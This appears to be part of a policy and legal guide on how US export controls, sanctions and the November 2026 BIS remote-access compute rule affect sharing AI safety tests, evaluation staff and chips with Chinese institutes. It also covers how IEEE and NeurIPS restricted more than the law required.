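If BAAI is the only member on the list, the agency could avoid most of the problem by asking China to send someone from another institute. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT both evaluate AI systems, so the agency might not lose much expertise. But China might refuse to choose its delegation based on an American list.

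### Companies that listed bodies own

BIS named ten Zhipu companies because listing a parent did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 changed this by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List or certain other restricted lists.

National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how to add up ownership. If BAAI owned 30% of a start-up and Zhipu owned 20%, the total would be 50% and the rule would cover the start-up. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If BAAI owned half of company A, and A owned half of company B, the rule would cover both, even though BAAI's economic share of B would be only 25%.

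The test depends on ownership, not control. If a listed institute owned 49% of a company and appointed most of its directors, the company would still fall outside the rule. The rule also covers only entities that a listed entity owns, so Zhipu's listing would not extend to Tsinghua, where its technology began. It does not suit safety bodies well, because universities and networks like CnAISDA usually have no shareholders. An international agency would not become an affiliate of BAAI by giving BAAI a seat on a scientific board.

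The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Beijing suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals.

In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also ends. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule's text, so the rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. In December 2026 a lab can still treat an unlisted subsidiary of Zhipu as unlisted, as long as the subsidiary will not pass the material to its parent. An agreement meant to last beyond January should require each Chinese company to disclose its owners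 now.

### The pause in listings and DeepSeek

For more than a year, the Entity List was a poor guide to which Chinese organisations worried the US government. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the review committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters also reported that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest gap in more than a decade.

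The report relied on unnamed sources, who said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. BIS didn't directly answer questions about the delay. If the account is right, the Commerce Department can lose the committee's vote and still stop an addition by not publishing it.

The pause ended on 23 November 2026, but not for organisations in China. BIS listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS saw a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies any diversion and plans to challenge the listing.

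BIS left footnote 4 off the new entries. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the omission made the entries nearly useless against Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

DeepSeek's position does not seem to have changed since June. A late-November Reuters story, reposted by HeadTopics as *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, repeated the earlier report and mentioned no new decision. An unpublished vote doesn't create a licence requirement, so an American lab can still send DeepSeek EAR99 material under the ordinary rules for China.

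The lab should still be careful, because a State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. If the lab knew that its material would go to a military-intelligence body, it would need a licence even if DeepSeek were not listed. BIS can also restrict exports to DeepSeek by sending a letter to one company, and other labs might not know because such letters are private.

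The pause makes it easier to check whether an institute is on the Entity List. BIS added no Chinese institute between the end of October 2025 and the Megaspeed listings, which covered only companies in Southeast Asia. A lab that found no entry for CAICT in early November 2025 should therefore have got the same result in late November 2026. It should search again in January, when the truce could end and BIS could add dozens of names at once.

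### The BAAI researcher

BAAI's entry names the institute but not its staff, and section 744.11 does not mention people on secondment. So the lab has to determine whether BAAI is a party to the transaction, which depends on what the researcher is doing when he receives the file.

If BAAI has sent him to represent it, the institute is the end user of whatever he learns. The lab then needs a licence to give him anything subject to the EAR, whether in Geneva or California. Without one, he can read the 380 public questions in the biology test, but not the 100 unpublished EAR99 questions or the scoring key. His Swiss colleague could read all of these without a licence.

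The case is harder if BAAI seconds him to the agency. The argument for letting him read the file is that the agency would be the recipient, and he would be reading it for the agency and under its direction. On this view BAAI is not a party, just as a law firm does not become a party to a case when one of its lawyers hears it as a temporary judge.

He will probably go back to Beijing, and although a machine can stay in Geneva, he will remember how an unpublished test works. If he explains it to his colleagues at BAAI, the institute will have received American technology without a licence. A lab that knew this was likely, or deliberately avoided finding out, could be liable.

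So the terms of the secondment matter more than what it is called. If BAAI still pays him, expects reports and wants him back with new skills, the lab should treat him as acting for BAAI. The lab has a much better argument that he isn't if he has resigned or taken several years of unpaid leave, has a contract and salary from the agency, and has promised in writing not to share the material with BAAI. Even then the argument is untested, and the lab should ask BIS for an advisory opinion before relying on it.

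| What the lab would share | He acts for BAAI, or BAAI still pays and directs him | He works only for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 380 public questions | No licence | No licence |
| 100 EAR99 questions and the scoring key | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Probably no licence |
| 20 pathogen protocols | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | The agency needs a licence for Geneva; he also needs one unless he meets the conditions for regular staff |
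| An account on the model, which stays in the United States | Unsettled, and risky | Probably the same as for the agency's other Chinese staff |
| Comments on a published paper | No licence if they contain nothing unpublished and technical | Probably no licence, even for EAR99 details |

It is unsettled whether the lab may give BAAI an account on its model, because the model's replies may be exports even if using the model is not. For the agency's Chinese employee, the lab has to worry only about the few replies that match an entry on the control list, but for BAAI even an ordinary EAR99 reply might need a licence. BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing would help the lab, but it did not concern a customer on the Entity List.

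A sensible arrangement would let the institute's researcher write test questions and send them to the lab, since the lab needs no licence to receive them. An American colleague could run them on the model and give him only the scores.

The agency has its own reason to accept these limits. If BIS believed that the researcher was passing files to Beijing, it could tell the lab that the agency posed an unacceptable risk of acting for BAAI. The lab would then need a licence to send the agency any items BIS specified, even if the recipient in Geneva was Swiss.

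## Step 5: Sharing computing power for joint tests

For its second project, the Geneva agency wants 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to test a Chinese company's model. None of the chips would go to China. BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but Switzerland is not one of them. Before 19 November 2026, an American seller would have had little reason to ask BIS about the order, but now the need for a licence may depend on whose model the agency tests.

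The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which BIS then issued, according to BIS (2026). They wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not buy. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world, a requirement BIS repeated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But they could apparently pay data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to run their programs. According to National Law Review, both countries, along with Thailand and Indonesia, became leading importers of the chips.

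### How BIS measures computing power

The rule depends on total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS takes the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, doubles it and multiplies the result by the bit length of the operation. In one such step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers:

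2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,832

At 16 bits the chip works at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, and the rule limits this sum to 12 million.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | 500 chips | 1,000 chips | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 7.9 million | 15.8 million | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 18 million | 36 million | 333 |
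| B300 | 54,000 | 27 million | 54 million | 222 |

The agency's 1,000 H100s are over the limit. 500 H100s would be under it, but 500 of the newer B300s would be more than double the limit.

The limit is low compared with what developers use to train the largest models. At the speed assumed in Step 1, 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old entry for model weights. Testing needs much less computing than training, because a few servers with eight chips each can run a copy of a large model. The agency could do most of its tests within the limit, though retraining a large model to see whether its refusals are easy to remove might exceed it.

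### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. They need a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", following a presidential order.)

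The law firm WilmerHale explains that the limit applies to the computing power these companies receive, not to the size of the data centre. The agency could therefore install all 1,000 chips and reserve 400 of them, or 6.3 million TPP, for the Chinese company's model. The test would take longer but could do the same work, because TPP measures speed and the rule sets no limit on time. The agency would need to separate the 400 chips properly, because BIS might count all 1,000 if the agency's software could spread the test over the whole cluster.

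BIS may still count chips together if they are split between two cities, because it adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so 500 chips in Geneva and 500 in Oslo would count together if one system assigned work to both.

When the agency rents computing power, the provider's other customers can affect whether a licence is needed. Suppose a Swiss cloud company already rents 400 H100s to a Chinese robotics firm, and the agency rents another 500 for its test. If the test counts as computing for a Chinese company, the provider's total is 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, and the next shipment of chips to that data centre needs a licence. The rule also covers indirect access, so the result would be the same if the robotics firm rented its chips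 through a Swiss reseller.

#### Duties after delivery

The chips remain under the rule after they arrive. If the agency bought 1,000 chips to test American models and later gave a Chinese company access to more than 757 of them, BIS would treat this change of use as a transfer within Switzerland, and the agency would need a licence even though it had not exported anything. A seller who ships without a licence has to warn the buyer about this in advance.

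Chip sellers also have to find out who uses their customers' data centres. BIS expects them to obtain information about how a data centre checks its users, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those users. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. An international agency might want to keep the names of the companies it tests confidential, and its member states might insist on this. A seller might then refuse to supply the agency with chips, even if the agency never tested a Chinese model.

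Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". A new facility like the agency's does not get these 90 days. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence when the period ends. The agency's supporters could ask BIS to exempt safety testing when they comment on the rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

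#### The older 50% test

Keeping below 12 million TPP may not be enough, because BIS has also announced a new reading of its 2023 control on chips for Chinese companies. According to WilmerHale, BIS now considers that the control applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS claims the control has meant this since 2023, but Morrison Foerster considers this open to challenge. Nvidia already refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

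The 50% test makes a small cluster riskier in one respect. If the agency bought only 500 H100s and let a Chinese company use 300, the company would have just 4.7 million TPP but 60% of the cluster. If the company used 400 chips out of 1,000, it would be below both limits.

### Is a test computing "for" the company?

If the Chinese company's engineers log in and use the chips, the agency is clearly providing computing power to the company. This is less clear when the agency runs the tests itself. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, but a safety test can benefit both the company and the public.

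The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a similar phrase in May 2025, when it warned about supplying computing power to train models "for or on behalf of" Chinese entities, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. That warning concerned a customer who ends up with a trained model, and a company does not get one from an ordinary safety test. The new rule is broader because its description of the restricted use does not mention training, and BIS writes in its explanation that it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them.

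The table gives the likely answers for a test that uses more than 757 H100s.

| What happens | Is the computing "to or for" the company? |
|---|---|
| The company's engineers run their own tests on the agency's chips | Yes |
| The agency retrains the model and gives the company the new weights | Almost certainly |
| The company pays for a test and receives detailed private results | Probably |
| An agreement requires the test, and all member states receive the result | Unsettled; the agency has the better argument |
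| The agency downloads an open model, tests it on its own initiative and publishes the scores | Probably not |

The agency can argue that it runs a compulsory test for its member states rather than the company, much as a tax inspector audits a shop for the government. But this argument is weaker if the company receives a full record of its model's failures, because the company can use that record to build a better model. The agency could share only the scores and a list of the safeguards that need repair, but that would make the test less useful for safety.

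### Is an institute or an international agency a "company"?

Section 744.24 refers to "companies", but BIS also uses "entity" when explaining the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule covers universities and state research bodies such as CAICT. The agency should assume that it covers Chinese institutes until BIS confirms otherwise. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent military and intelligence uses of AI, and it would be strange for BIS to restrict an online game company but not a state laboratory. A lawyer for the agency could still argue that BIS chose the narrower word deliberately, since its 2023 control on chip exports covers entities.

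The agency has its headquarters in Switzerland and is not a company in the ordinary sense. China would be a member rather than a parent company, so its membership alone should not bring the agency under the 2023 control. If the headquarters were in Shanghai, the control could require a licence for any advanced chips the agency received, even at an office in Geneva.

### Other places for the chips

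The agency could avoid section 744.24 by using chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. BIS's older advice that cloud computing is not an export still seems to apply to those chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows that advice without overturning it. This would work well for an open Chinese model, which the agency can download. But a Chinese company might refuse to send the weights of an unreleased model to a server in Virginia, where American authorities could demand a copy.

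Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill described in Step 3, could give BIS a clearer basis for restricting foreign use of chips in the United States as well. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless Congress acts before its term ends in early January 2027.

The bill also casts doubt on the November rule, because BIS had supported the bill, apparently thinking it needed the extra power. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose all of the rule without that power. BIS has a strong case for requiring a licence for new shipments of chips, since it has long restricted exports according to their use. It also has a reasonable case for covering changes of use, because the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use. Its case is weaker against data centres that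 continue what they were already doing, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition they would break.

Putting the chips in China is legally possible but unrealistic at present. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and began to review applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include testing by an independent laboratory and screening of remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, which would include any Chinese institutes that used the cluster remotely. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking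 equipment to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three.

Chinese chips would not solve the problem either. In 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" the EAR, so an American lab would hesitate to run its tests on them.

### Chip features for checking an agreement

If countries agreed to limit AI training, they would need to check where each other's chips were and perhaps what they were doing. Software on the chips could help with this. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country some of its chips are in. One method is to time how quickly a chip answers servers at known locations, since a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. Tang and Tran report that early versions are accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to show that a chip had been moved from Geneva to Asia, but might not show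 which side of a border it was on. Recording what a chip computes would give inspectors more information, but would also expose more of the user's private work.

China would probably want to examine such a feature before relying on it. Nvidia says its software cannot disable a chip, but Chinese engineers could not confirm this without access to the code and perhaps the circuit design. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered entities covers both advanced chips and related technology. The deemed-export exemption in Step 2 would not help an institute in Beijing that wanted its own copy of the design.

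The licence requirement might not cover the whole design. Under the "required" test from Step 1, 3E001 covers only the technology responsible for a chip's controlled performance, and a circuit that reports the chip's location does not make the chip calculate faster. A chipmaker could argue that the design of this circuit is EAR99. The argument would be stronger if the circuit were on a separate small chip on the circuit board, because inspectors could then study it without seeing the processor's design. A circuit inside the processor would be harder to remove or bypass, but also harder to show to China without revealing controlled technology.

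The standards exclusion would not cover 3E001 technology, because BIS controls it for more than anti-terrorism reasons. Publishing the design would take it outside the EAR and let both countries look for weaknesses. But the chipmaker would have to give up its trade secrets, and smugglers could study the design too.

Chinese chips would need the same feature, or the agreement would allow checks on only one side. American engineers who helped a Chinese factory add it to advanced chips could need a licence for their work, even if they used only published designs. If the manufacturer were Huawei, sending it an unpublished EAR99 design would also require a licence because Huawei is on the Entity List.

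## How organisations restrict more than the law requires

An American lab needs a licence to send Huawei an unpublished chip design, but not to ask a Huawei engineer what she thinks of a journal article. Lawyers and conference organisers often miss this difference and cut off contact with an organisation because it is on a US government list, although most of the lists forbid much less than that.

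### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers, 2019

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Within two weeks the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York society that publishes journals and technical standards, told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers, a ban it confirmed on 29 May. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, IEEE believed that US rules kept Huawei staff out of "certain activities that are not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review.

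The exclusion for manuscripts in Step 1 already covered papers sent to a journal's reviewers, and the Entity List doesn't restrict the comments that Huawei's staff send back. The worry was understandable, though, because reviewers read a paper before the public does, and sending Huawei unpublished technology normally requires a licence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the China Computer Federation, a society for computer scientists, said it would suspend all dealings with IEEE. IEEE had meanwhile asked the US government what the controls covered and, according to the South China Morning Post, was told that they did not apply to its publishing. IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June, four days after confirming it.

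IEEE's president explained the mistake in a letter to members, *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019). He wrote that the society had wanted to protect volunteers and members from legal risk "that could have involved significant penalties", and promised that all members could continue to take part in IEEE's "open and public activities". That wording left it unclear whether all members could also take part in closed technical meetings, which posed a harder problem for American companies.

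### Standards meetings with Huawei, 2019 to 2024

Companies write technical standards together so that, for example, one maker's phone works on another's network. To argue for a design, an engineer may have to explain her company's unpublished work. After May 2019, doing this with a Huawei engineer in the room required a licence, even if the technology was EAR99, because it released the technology to a listed company. American firms therefore had better grounds for caution than IEEE did, but they could still have attended the meetings, listened, and discussed published work.

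BIS foresaw part of the problem and, on 22 May 2019, issued a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, work with Huawei on 5G standards in a recognised standards body. It removed the 5G provision that August because it had decided existing rules were enough. It also posted an advisory opinion on how the exclusion for published information applied to Huawei. BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) records that the bureau later rescinded the opinion and took it off its website.

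BIS's rule of July 2024 describes American companies that stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because organisations on the Entity List other than Huawei might be taking part. The companies often couldn't check, because standards bodies generally don't know who their participants work for. Some standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation told BIS that unless the rules changed, it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend.

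Most of this evidence comes from companies and standards groups that wanted looser rules, and BIS did not count the meetings they missed. Still, BIS had little reason to exaggerate the harm from its own controls, and it concluded that American absence from standards work threatened security more than releasing some low-level technology would.

#### Three attempts at a repair

BIS first wrote a special permission for standards work in June 2020, then widened it twice.

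| Date | What a firm could release | Who could receive it | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Technology that was EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Developing or revising a standard in a standards organisation |
| September 2022 | The same, plus software at the same level and some cryptography | Any organisation on the Entity List, unless another EAR rule also required a licence | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard, with the intention of publishing it |
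| July 2024 | The same as in 2022 | Any end user restricted under part 744 of the EAR, including military ones | The same, plus work on standards already published and on mandatory ones |

BIS received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 version. All were broadly supportive, but most warned that firms were still unsure what they could do when listed organisations other than Huawei were present. For example, an engineer could legally explain her method to a Huawei representative, but could break the law by doing so if someone from another listed company was also present.

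The 2022 version covered the whole Entity List, but lifted only the licence requirement imposed by the list itself. Since June 2020 BIS had added more than 400 organisations whose entries also referred to other parts of the rules. A firm therefore had to find out which organisations were taking part and which provision applied to each. Commenters told BIS that large companies could afford this checking more easily than small ones.

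In 2024 BIS changed the EAR so that they no longer apply at all to the material when a firm releases it for standards work. The firm therefore no longer has to know who receives it, at least for export-control purposes. Under the 2022 wording, the permission did not cover mandatory standards or every restricted participant. Commenters partly persuaded BIS by pointing out that the Russian and American aviation authorities both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards that countries often make mandatory.

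The first fix came 13 months after Huawei's listing, and the full fix came five years and two months after it. A week later, BIS had to issue *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024) because the July rule had accidentally changed some unrelated Entity List wording.

#### What a firm may share now

Suppose an American engineer and a BAAI delegate are in a group drafting a public standard for testing chatbots. The standards exclusion lets the engineer explain her lab's unpublished EAR99 scoring method to the whole group, but not a protocol for growing a listed pathogen.

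The release also has to be made for work on the standard. If the BAAI delegate asks an American participant over dinner how her lab trains its models, and the answer is unrelated to the draft, the ordinary rules apply to it. In 2022 BIS warned that one-to-one conversations unrelated to standards work were not covered.

BIS accepts that a standard can be public even if the standards body charges membership fees, as long as any interested member of the public can pay them and join. An organisation that did not help write the standard can also use the exclusion, for example when it tests products against the published text.

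BIS's 2024 definition of standards work is less helpful for reports of accidents and attacks. One organisation had told BIS that it was losing urgent information about cyber incidents because the 2022 definition did not cover general exchanges among its members. Another commenter warned that listed companies might not report security flaws they had found if standards bodies excluded them. BIS agreed that limits on sharing could harm security, but the 2024 definition still covers only work on a standard. An AI lab could use an incident to explain to a standards committee why a draft test needs changing, but it would have a weaker case for circulating unpublished technical details of every incident just to keep members informed.

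### NeurIPS and the wrong search tool, 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for authors submitting papers. The California foundation that runs the conference wrote that US law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It would therefore refuse their papers. The handbook identified these institutions by linking to a search tool run by the Treasury's sanctions office.

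The tool covers several lists with different effects. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary written for AI practitioners, explains that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC appear in it because they are on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That list bars Americans from trading the companies' securities but does not cover reviewing their research. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a Wired article, differs in describing the linked database as also including the Entity List. Neither list prohibits a conference from publishing a paper.

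The China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS on 25 March and asked Chinese researchers not to write or review papers for it. Within two days, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large national science body, said it would stop funding trips to the conference and would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements. The Chinese Association of Automation also urged its members to stay away, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review any papers that year.

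On 27 March, NeurIPS narrowed the ban to the SDN list. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) admitted that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had also applied only to the SDN list.

#### The corrected policy

The new text is much closer to the law but still contains mistakes. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* places the sanctions office in the State Department, when it is part of the Treasury. The policy also states that US law "strictly" prohibits peer review for anyone on the SDN list, but no court has directly decided whether peer review is a prohibited service, as the practitioners' commentary points out.

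US sanctions law exempts informational materials, which should protect the import of a finished paper. It is less clear whether the exemption covers peer review, because reviewers and editors help the author improve an unfinished paper. In a 2024 court settlement, the Treasury accepted that some blocked people could speak at public conferences, but only under narrow conditions, such as no payments and no technical assistance. A conference could reasonably decide not to risk its own money to settle the question.

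Even the narrower ban could affect many people. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873. NeurIPS also refuses papers from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with a blocked person. It doesn't explain how close the connection must be, so a professor who once advised a blocked company can't tell from the policy whether he may submit.

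#### What the apology did not repair

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its sanction and still would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese researcher who had helped to run the review process in earlier years told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how many papers the conference lost. But it suggests that some Chinese researchers now had a reason to stay away that changing the handbook could not remove.

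NeurIPS's correction may also be less secure than IEEE's. IEEE had an answer from the department that wrote the rules, whereas NeurIPS only revised its own reading of the rules. If the Treasury took a stricter view of what counts as a service, or of who is affiliated with a blocked person, the foundation's lawyers might have to reconsider. The Transmitter quotes Yasser Roudi, a scientist in London, who wanted the organisers to tell authors in the handbook whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

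### Why lawyers overcorrect

Civil liability under US export controls and sanctions is generally strict, so an organisation can owe a penalty for an honest mistake, although intent matters for criminal charges. An editor can therefore cause a violation by sending a restricted file to a listed institute because she didn't recognise its English name.

Penalties can be painful for a small organisation. Intevac paid $115,000 to settle a case over one Russian employee, described in Step 2, and a company also has to pay its lawyers and explain the case to its customers. The largest penalties are far higher. For a conference that depends on thousands of unpaid reviewers, the fear that a volunteer might be personally liable probably matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

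Vague terms make this fear worse. "Service" could mean a week of consulting or two paragraphs of comments on a paper. "Affiliated" could mean an employee, a former student or a co-author. A lawyer who can't tell what a term covers will usually advise the client to avoid anything it might cover, especially if the client wants an answer before a submission deadline.

The lawyer's client also gets little of the benefit from sharing. Suppose a lab could share a test method that would save a Chinese institute $50,000 of work, and the lab's lawyer estimates a 1% chance that the exchange will cost the lab $1 million in fines and fees. The expected cost is $10,000, so the two sides together would gain $40,000. But the lab would bear all the cost and receive none of the saving, so it refuses. If the method prevents an accident, most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about the exchange.

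Screening software also encourages organisations to restrict more than the law requires. It can search many lists for a name in a second, but someone still has to read what each listing forbids. Rejecting every match is quicker for a busy organiser and needs no legal training. NeurIPS's original policy did this on a large scale.

The habit extends to work that is clearly legal. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His research is public, but he is still careful about dealing with colleagues in China because he fears scrutiny. Export law would let him discuss his published papers with almost anyone, but he could still face a suspicious employer or a damaging investigation, so better legal advice might not change his behaviour.

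### The case for caution

The government has taken a strict view of ordinary academic work before. The Treasury once required American journals to get permission before editing papers by researchers in embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. According to The Transmitter, it reversed that ruling in 2004, allowing IEEE's journals to continue editing and reviewing such papers. Export controls and sanctions are separate laws, but a lawyer who remembered the Treasury's earlier rule had some reason in 2019 to doubt that peer review was safe.

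The government can also withdraw its reassurances. BIS withdrew its 2019 opinion on Huawei, and in June 2026 it treated the use of two AI models as an export after years of advice suggesting that such use was not one. An organisation that shares everything the law allows has to be prepared for the legal limits to change.

A lab that gives a listed institute an unpublished way to defeat a model's safeguards can't take it back, whereas IEEE could reinstate a Huawei reviewer within days. That is a strong reason to withhold the method while the lab asks BIS about it, but a weak reason to cancel the meeting, because the two sides can still discuss published work. Exclusion can also be hard to undo, as NeurIPS found when CAST kept its sanction.

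IEEE's lawyers could have asked their question first and suspended only the reviews that worried them. The standards firms could have kept attending without their engineers discussing unpublished designs. Both would have avoided most of the legal risk and lost much less. The Geneva agency could do the same with its BAAI researcher. If it copied the first NeurIPS policy, it would send him home and lose the work he can do without a licence.

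### What each list forbids

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies adds to the confusion because its name sounds severe. Its main legal effect is to restrict what the Defense Department may buy. Being listed can damage a company's reputation and make a lab's lawyers nervous, but it doesn't put the company on the Entity List or the SDN list. A company can be on several lists, as Huawei is, so a lab has to check each one and follow every restriction that applies.

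The table shows the effect of each list on its own. It assumes that the test file is unpublished and EAR99, that no standards or publication exclusion applies, and that the recipient will not use the file for weapons.

| List | What it forbids | May an American review the organisation's paper for a journal? | May an American lab send it the test file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Sending the organisation items subject to the EAR without a licence, to the extent its entry specifies | Yes | Only with a licence, if the entry covers all items subject to the EAR |
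| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings, including services | Unsettled; NeurIPS treats it as forbidden | No, unless the Treasury permits it or an exemption applies |
| Chinese military companies (Pentagon) | Certain purchases by the Defense Department; not private research contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading the companies' securities | Yes | Yes |

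## What officials may share, and how a licence is obtained

American officials and labs work under different rules when they give China the results of a model test. The export rules contain a standing permission for the US government, so an official will seldom need a licence. But she must obey secrecy and spending laws that don't bind the lab, and the lab may have told her in confidence much of what she knows about the model.

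### What binds a federal employee

An executive order of 2009 lets the government classify information that it owns, produces or controls, if disclosure would damage national security. A lab's own test results are therefore not classified, but a government report on the same model can be, for instance if the testers compared its attacks with methods that an intelligence agency uses. The lab could still describe its results to China, subject to the EAR. The official could not describe hers until someone with the authority had declassified them or approved the disclosure. (Nuclear Restricted Data has stricter rules of its own.)

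The same order presumes that leaking information that a foreign government gave in confidence damages national security. If China privately warned the Treasury about a weakness in a widely used model, officials might be unable to warn American labs without China's consent.

Separate rules protect company secrets. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. A lab that lets government testers use its unreleased model has not given them permission to share their findings with the Chinese government, so the official should get the lab's written consent before sharing them.

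Since 2011, Congress has also used yearly spending laws to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically authorises it. This condition is known as the Wolf Amendment. Later versions also allow work that either body certifies, after consulting the FBI, as carrying no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

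The White House office took part in a US–China dialogue in May 2011 despite the condition. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not limit the President's diplomacy in this way, but GAO found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the event. The condition does not cover the Treasury, which proposed the new AI incident channel, or the Commerce Department, whose staff test models. It probably would not cover work with an agency that has many members either, because it applies to bilateral work.

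### Licence Exception GOV

US officials may export under part of Licence Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the EAR. According to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this part covers items that a US department or agency sends or receives solely for its official use. It also covers US programmes with foreign governments or international organisations, if the law authorises the programme and the President controls it by other means.

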